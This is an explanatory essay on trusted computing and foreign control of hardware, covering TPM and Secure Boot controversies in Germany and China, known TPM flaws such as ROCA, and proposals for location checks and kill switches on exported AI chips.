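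The startup failures of 2026 closely resemble the accidental failure that the BSI warned of in August 2013, although they came from Secure Boot and faulty firmware, while the BSI had tied its warning to TPM 2.0. The BSI's worst case was permanent damage, and there is no sign of that. On all four laptops in SUSIv8, the setup menu could reload the factory keys, which should restore the missing certificate on similar PCs.

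Owners could do little about the faulty firmware themselves. WinFuture advised them to wait for an update from their motherboard's manufacturer. If the manufacturer no longer supports the board, no corrected firmware will come, and the PC will keep its old certificates permanently.

Owners of ordinary PCs can still switch Secure Boot off. *Secure Boot certificates expire in 2026*, from the German Linux PC seller TUXEDO Computers, recommends doing so in general. Microsoft advises against it because the computer then loses its protection against malware that loads before the operating system. Microsoft's advice is better for most Windows users, since Secure Boot with an out-of-date list still blocks much of what it blocked before.

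The certificates that Windows uses to recognise Microsoft's update servers also expire, on 17 May and 19 June 2027, according to Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027* (2026). Most devices will get new ones through the normal monthly updates, but some versions of Windows need an administrator to act. The headline of Pogorelec (2026) gives the risk for machines that miss the change: *Windows PCs missing key updates could lose security fixes in 2027*.

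All of these events were accidents or routine maintenance, so they aren't evidence that Microsoft would deliberately lock a customer out. The July failures do show that a change sent from outside can stop a PC from starting. An agency with its own key exchange key can keep Microsoft from changing the lists, and it can test system updates before installing them, though it can't go without them for long.

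### Whether a foreign government can get in

SUSIv8 addressed the risk from foreign governments, which the BSI's statement of August 2013 had not mentioned. The BSI wrote in SUSIv8 that a third party's signing keys could leak through an illegal attack, or that state agencies could obtain them legally, a particular concern when the keys were abroad. A government with such a key could sign a malicious bootloader, and Secure Boot would accept it. The owner cannot check how well the third party guards its keys and might never learn of a leak.

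This is a more precise version of the fear in Beuth's article, and it concerns Microsoft's signing keys, not the TPM. The BSI did not report that any government had obtained one of these keys.

Evidence about the TPM came in March 2015, when the American news site The Intercept used documents from Snowden to report on a 2010 CIA conference. It wrote that researchers there had boasted they could extract BitLocker's keys and so decrypt a computer's data. In *Can the NSA Break Microsoft's BitLocker?*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier compared the report with the researchers' own summary of their talk and found the summary much less definite.

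The researchers had used power analysis. A chip's power consumption varies slightly with the calculations it performs, so someone who measures it closely enough while the chip uses a secret key can work out the key. They had applied known attacks of this kind to TPMs from five manufacturers, and could also pick up the electromagnetic signals of a chip that was still on its board. They wrote that with a TPM's private key, they could read data encrypted with that key and alter the expected values in sealed data, so that BitLocker would not notice a change to the firmware.

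Schneier pointed out that the attack works only while the chip is running and holds the key. He did not think it meant that the NSA could take an encrypted disk and recover the key, or that BitLocker was broken.

Here the chip itself was the weak point. But the attacker needs physical access to the computer and specialised equipment, so the method suits an attack on one official's laptop rather than every PC in a ministry. The work also predates TPM 2.0. It is weak evidence against a hidden master key, because an agency that had one would have less use for such laborious methods. But intelligence agencies keep secrets from one another too, so one agency might not know of a key that another held.

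Schneier had two further reasons for suspicion. The FBI had pressed Microsoft in 2005 to build a backdoor into BitLocker, though he thought it had failed. Starting with Windows 8, Microsoft also removed a component of BitLocker's encryption called the Elephant Diffuser, and he saw no reason for the removal except to weaken the encryption. Both points concern Microsoft's software and its relations with the American government, not the TPM.

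A much simpler way to read an encrypted disk became public in January 2026, when Forbes reported that Microsoft had given the FBI BitLocker recovery keys in response to a warrant. Windows can save a copy of the recovery key to the user's Microsoft account, and a court can then order Microsoft to hand it over. The key opens the disk without the TPM, so the FBI did not have to break the chip or the encryption.

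Microsoft can hand over stored keys under a warrant without contradicting its 2013 denial of a backdoor, but that distinction would not protect a foreign ministry whose keys Microsoft held. An organisation can fairly easily avoid this risk by keeping its recovery keys on its own servers, so that Microsoft has no copy to hand over.

According to Muratovic, who cites a 2015 article, Germany rejected the TPM as an international ISO standard, mainly because nobody could completely rule out backdoors. This objection would apply to any TPM, because no owner can prove that a sealed chip has no backdoor.

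### Whether a German chip would be safer

Buying from a German manufacturer would partly address Weis's worry about secretly copied keys, because the maker would be under German law. Infineon, based near Munich, was one such manufacturer. It is among the large suppliers of TPMs and had belonged to the industry alliance that preceded the TCG.

Infineon's chips have also had weaknesses. In a comment under Schneier's post, Dirk Praet recalled that the researcher Christopher Tarnovsky had demonstrated a successful attack on an Infineon TPM at a security conference in 2010. Praet said the work took about six months and the laboratory equipment cost about $200,000. As with the CIA research, the attacker needed physical possession of the chip, but the equipment cost is small for an intelligence service.

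In October 2017, researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic and their partners disclosed a more serious flaw, which became known as ROCA. An Infineon software library used in TPMs and smart cards generated weak keys for RSA, a widely used encryption method. An RSA key pair has a public half, which anyone may see, and a private half, which nobody should be able to calculate from the public one. The library chose its secret numbers according to a pattern, which made this calculation feasible for common key lengths. An attacker needed only the public key and enough computing power, not access to the chip.

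The affected products had passed security certification under the Common Criteria, the international scheme for evaluating IT products, and the BSI itself had certified Infineon chips that contained the library. Evaluators had missed the flaw for years. ROCA affected keys that the chips generated themselves, as the German ministries had wanted TPMs to do, but not keys generated elsewhere with sound software and loaded into the chip. The ministries' demand was still reasonable as protection against a dishonest manufacturer, but it doesn't protect against a manufacturer's carelessness.

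Nothing suggests that Infineon weakened the keys on purpose. A domestic supplier makes it harder for a foreign government to demand copies of keys in secret, and it gives German authorities more influence if something goes wrong. But the chip's code can still contain errors, and the certificate was no substitute for a review by outside cryptographers before the library went into millions of devices. A German TPM would not have prevented the startup failures of July 2026 either, because the certificates would still have come from Microsoft and the firmware from the PC makers.

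## Other states and foreign-controlled chips, from PCs to AI processors

### China's own chip and its exclusion of Windows 8

While the German government tried to persuade the industry to change the TPM, the Chinese government had its own specification. On 22 November 2012, three days after Germany published its white paper, the State Cryptography Administration's *Trusted computing* (2012) came into force as the Chinese standard for platforms with a chip called the Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM). The TCM does much the same job as a TPM but uses Chinese algorithms, including SM2 for public-key cryptography and SM3 for hashing. A revised standard for the chip's interface, the National Cryptography Administration's *Trusted computing* (2020), took effect in July 2021.

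China backed its standard by requiring a certificate from its regulator before anyone could sell or use hardware in the country whose core function was encryption. The conference slides *Introduction on the Commercial Cryptography Scheme in China* (2015), which describe the rule, list TPM chips as an example of such hardware and state that the law allowed no foreign encryption products. The rule exempted software and firmware, which might have left room for a TPM that runs as code on the main processor.

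Lenovo's *TPM adapter replacement (for Chinese Mainland only)* says that the company does not support the built-in TPM in mainland China, and that customers there can install a TCM or a TPM on a small plug-in card. Buyers therefore opt in by installing the card, and can remove it later. This is close to the hardware off-switch that German ministries had asked for in 2003, although the reason for it is more likely China's encryption rules than concern for owners.

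A domestic chip does not necessarily give its owner more control, however. The Chinese-developed operating system openEuler also supports a Trusted Platform Control Module, which uses the TCM for its cryptography. openEuler's *Trusted Platform Control Module* describes a component that measures software, uses a library of policies to determine the response, and connects to a management centre that handles those policies. A TPM only records and reports, so whoever runs the management centre has more power over the machine than a TPM gives anyone. In a German agency, the IT department could run the centre, but the same design would work with a security service in charge.

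In May 2014 China's central state purchasing office announced that it would accept no computers with Windows 8 installed, according to the South China Morning Post. The exclusion covered new desktops, laptops and tablets for government offices. According to TechRadar's *Chinese government bans Windows 8*, it did not affect sales to businesses or private buyers, or apparently upgrades of older government machines.

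The Chinese government's brief statement did not explain the exclusion, according to the Associated Press' *China rules out Windows 8 for government computers* (2014). TechRadar reported that the notice mentioned energy-saving products, while the state news agency Xinhua cited safety concerns after Microsoft ended support for Windows XP that April. The exclusion coincided with an American indictment of five Chinese military officers for spying.

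None of these reasons involves TPM 2.0, so the exclusion is poor evidence that China shared Germany's technical objection. Xinhua's reason still concerned dependence on a foreign company, which had decided when Chinese computers would stop getting security fixes. China also made a condition binding by writing it into government purchases, as the FSFE had unsuccessfully urged Germany to do.

### How an AI chip can show where it is

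The United States restricts exports of powerful AI chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), to China. Smugglers get around the restrictions by buying through other countries. Some American lawmakers and researchers therefore want chips to include features that help enforce the restrictions. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes two approaches. A chip could let an outside authority determine its location, or it could determine its own location and restrict its operation in a country under export controls.

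Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, explain a check that measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. In outline, it works like this:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip its own secret key and updates the firmware so that the chip can answer location checks. Avellar and Grunewald suggest storing the key in a TPM or something similar.
2. A landmark server at a known location sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
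3. The chip signs the number with its key and returns it.
4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature. A correct signature on a fresh number shows that somebody with that chip's key has just answered.
5. The server converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The conversion uses a simple formula:

greatest distance = signal speed × (total delay − processing time) / 2

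The division by two accounts for the signal travelling both ways. In optical fibre it covers about 200 km per millisecond. Suppose a server in Singapore gets its answer after 5 milliseconds, 1 of which the chip spent signing. The signal travelled for 4 milliseconds, so the chip is at most 400 km away. It can't be in Beijing, about 4,500 km away, because an answer from there would take at least 45 milliseconds.

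A slow answer proves much less about where the chip is. A 50-millisecond delay could mean that the chip is in Beijing or that it is next door on a congested network. Using several landmarks helps because each one gives a maximum distance to the chip, and the chip must be within all of those distances.

The method can tell countries apart if they are not neighbours. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American think tank, puts its accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). An error of a third of a millisecond shifts the result that far under the formula above. The method could not reliably distinguish Singapore from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city just across the water, but it could distinguish both from mainland China.

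Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost less than $1 million to develop and the landmark servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year, small sums for a large chip maker. But the check works only once somebody has installed the chip and connected it to a network, so it can't detect smuggling on the way to the data centre.

Smugglers could also try to cheat by taking over a landmark server and falsifying its measurements. Or they could send the chip's traffic over an unusually fast private line, which would help if the operator had set a generous time limit to allow for ordinary networks. Delaying the chip's answers can obscure its location but can't make it look closer to a landmark.

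The most serious weakness may be the GPU's key, because a smuggler who owns the GPU can take as long as necessary to extract it, while a laptop thief has to attack a TPM before the owner notices. The smuggler could then put the key into another device near the landmark and move the GPU elsewhere. In the German debate, Weis feared that the manufacturer would secretly keep a copy of the key, whereas here the risk is that the owner will copy it without the manufacturer's consent.

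A location check becomes a usage limit if the chip must pass it to keep running normally. For example, the server could send a signed permit after each successful check, valid for perhaps 30 days, and the firmware could slow or stop the chip when the permit expires. The manufacturer could then restrict the chip by not renewing the permit, without sending a shutdown command.

### The H20 dispute and the Chip Security Act

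In May 2025 members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification for exported AI chips. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the American chip designer Nvidia over the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator wanted explanations and supporting documents, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025).

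Its statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, referred to American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. It also said that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was already mature.

A bill about future chips is not evidence of what is in chips already on sale. Even if Nvidia had mature shutdown technology, it may not have put it in the H20. Beuth had similarly inferred a backdoor in Windows 8 in 2013 from what Microsoft and the NSA might do with TPM 2.0. The Chinese suspicion had a firmer basis, though, because members of Congress were openly asking for control over exported chips.

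Nvidia replied that its products had no backdoors allowing remote access or control, Qian (2025) reported the next day in *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns*. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* extends the denial to all the company's GPUs and argues against ever building in such controls, because a kill switch, a way to disable a chip remotely, would be a single point of failure that hackers could exploit. Nvidia cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the NSA introduced in 1993. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it. Nvidia accepts remote functions like "find my phone" because they are optional software that the user controls.

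Nvidia has an obvious interest in this argument because it earns money from exports, but the security reasoning is sound for a switch that can disable thousands of GPUs at once. It is less persuasive against a published check that only reports a location. Buyers cannot verify Nvidia's denial, just as they could not verify Microsoft's in 2013.

Chinese authorities discouraged use of the H20 without waiting for proof. By 12 August they had sent notices to a range of companies, with the strongest advice against using the chip for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The BSI had likewise seen particular risks for the German administration. In early 2026 the US Commerce Department issued rules for selling Nvidia's more powerful H200 to approved customers in China, Newsday reported. The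 rules excluded the even more advanced Blackwell and Rubin chips.

The Chip Security Act passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. For tracking chips, the draft would accept inspections of data centres, assurances from companies or location signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November one of the bill's sponsors, Bill Foster, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do the tracking. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his claim.

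An Nvidia announcement soon supported Foster's account. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States to use a location tool called Fleet Intelligence. Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia had given no starting date. The tool already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. That figure shows that location checks work at scale with customers who cooperate, but not how well they would work against smugglers.

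In early December, Congress was still considering adding the Act to the annual defence bill. A scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had revived interest in chip controls. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed including a group of chip bills in the defence package (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65% (Marketplace, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026).

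### Germany's conditions applied to an AI chip

The strictest version of these proposals is a chip that must report its location to keep working. Nvidia denies selling such a chip, and the Chip Security Act does not specifically call for one. The German white paper predates this debate, so the verdicts in this table are extrapolated from its wording and are not a German government position.

| Condition in the 2012 white paper | A chip that must report its location to keep working |
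|---|---|
| The owner has complete control and can manage and monitor the system | Fails. The owner might be able to monitor the checks, but the manufacturer or the US government decides which locations are acceptable |
| A third party gets control only with the owner's conscious and informed consent | Passes on paper if the sales contract explains the check. A second-hand buyer may never see that contract |
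| The manufacturer delivers the system switched off | Fails. A smuggler would leave it off |
| The owner can switch it off later without harming functions that do not need it | Fails. AI calculations do not need a location check, but they would stop without one |

Consent is the hardest condition to judge. A ministry that reads and signs a clear contract has given informed consent, which most Windows users never did. But if no other supplier offers a comparable chip, the ministry can only accept the terms or go without the chip.

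A tool that only reports the location does better on the fourth condition, since the GPU can keep calculating with the tool switched off. But it may not stay voluntary. Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025 as opt-in software, and a year later announced that it would require the tool for a class of foreign customers. Nvidia had earlier defended features like "find my phone" on the grounds that they were optional. Similarly, the TPM began as a chip that owners activated themselves and later became a requirement of Windows 11.

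The German case is less comparable in purpose. Microsoft promoted the TPM as protection for the computer's owner, and defended having it on by default as a way to protect people who would never change the setting. A location check instead protects the exporting country against the buyer. The operator of a GPU data centre has its own administrators and gains no security from the check, so Microsoft's argument doesn't apply.

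Germany's remedy, an opt-out, doesn't transfer to AI chips either. It would have done Microsoft little harm, because an agency that switched off its TPM weakened only its own protection. With a location check, the few buyers who would most want to opt out are the ones the check is meant to catch. A government can reasonably insist on an opt-out from a TPM, but insisting on one from a location check amounts to asking the United States to give up the control.

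The BSI's warning of a "loss of control" still applies, as does its concern about accidental failure. If a chip needs a permit every 30 days, an expired certificate, a faulty firmware update or a long outage at the landmark servers could stop a hospital's or a ministry's computing. The Secure Boot failures of July 2026 came from similar maintenance. Washington could also deliberately withhold permits during a trade dispute, even from an ally whose chips were where they should be. The terms of sale would give it that power, whereas in 2013 a foreign government needed a hidden backdoor or a stolen key to do something similar to a German ministry.

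### Whether safeguards could make such controls acceptable

Publishing the design is one possible safeguard. If Nvidia released the firmware that answers location checks, foreign experts could confirm that it sends back only a signed number. This need not help smugglers much, because a good signature scheme stays secure as long as the key is secret, even if the method is public. Buyers would still have to trust that the chip contains the published design, a problem the TPM also had. Publication would also leave the chip's restrictions in place, although owners could see exactly how they work.

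Outside inspection could address the doubt about what is in the chip. Avellar and Grunewald propose independent auditors for export checks, accredited by the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the export controls but has a small budget and outdated technology. No such accreditation exists yet. US-approved auditors may satisfy Congress, but a foreign ministry would want to choose its own evaluators. Those evaluators might also miss flaws, as the evaluators of Infineon's chips missed ROCA.

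Inspectors could also check where the hardware is, instead of relying on a control inside the chip. Avellar and Grunewald discuss visits to data centres, live video tours, and random requests to send a particular GPU to a nearby US embassy within 24 to 48 hours. These methods leave the owner in full control of the chip, but people can deceive inspectors. In a 2026 indictment, American prosecutors alleged that three men connected with the server maker Super Micro had shown inspectors dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers after the real ones had gone to China. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Visits are also far more intrusive than a network message, so a government worried about American espionage might well prefer a chip-based location check to visits by American inspectors.

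Shared control of keys would most directly address the fear of a political shutdown. Suppose a chip stops only when it receives an order signed by two of three parties: the US government, the buyer's government and a neutral body. The US government could not then shut down the chip alone. But the other two parties could together block an order, so the United States would have to accept that some smuggled chips might keep running.

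The arrangement works differently with renewable permits. If each permit needs two signatures, either the United States or the buyer's government could stop the chip by refusing to sign, provided the neutral body also refused. If one signature is enough, the buyer's government can renew permits by itself, so the control is useless against that government. It could still work against private smugglers in a country that wants to stop them, such as an ally with its own export rules. No division of the keys would satisfy both the United States and China, whose government is the one the United States most wants to restrict.
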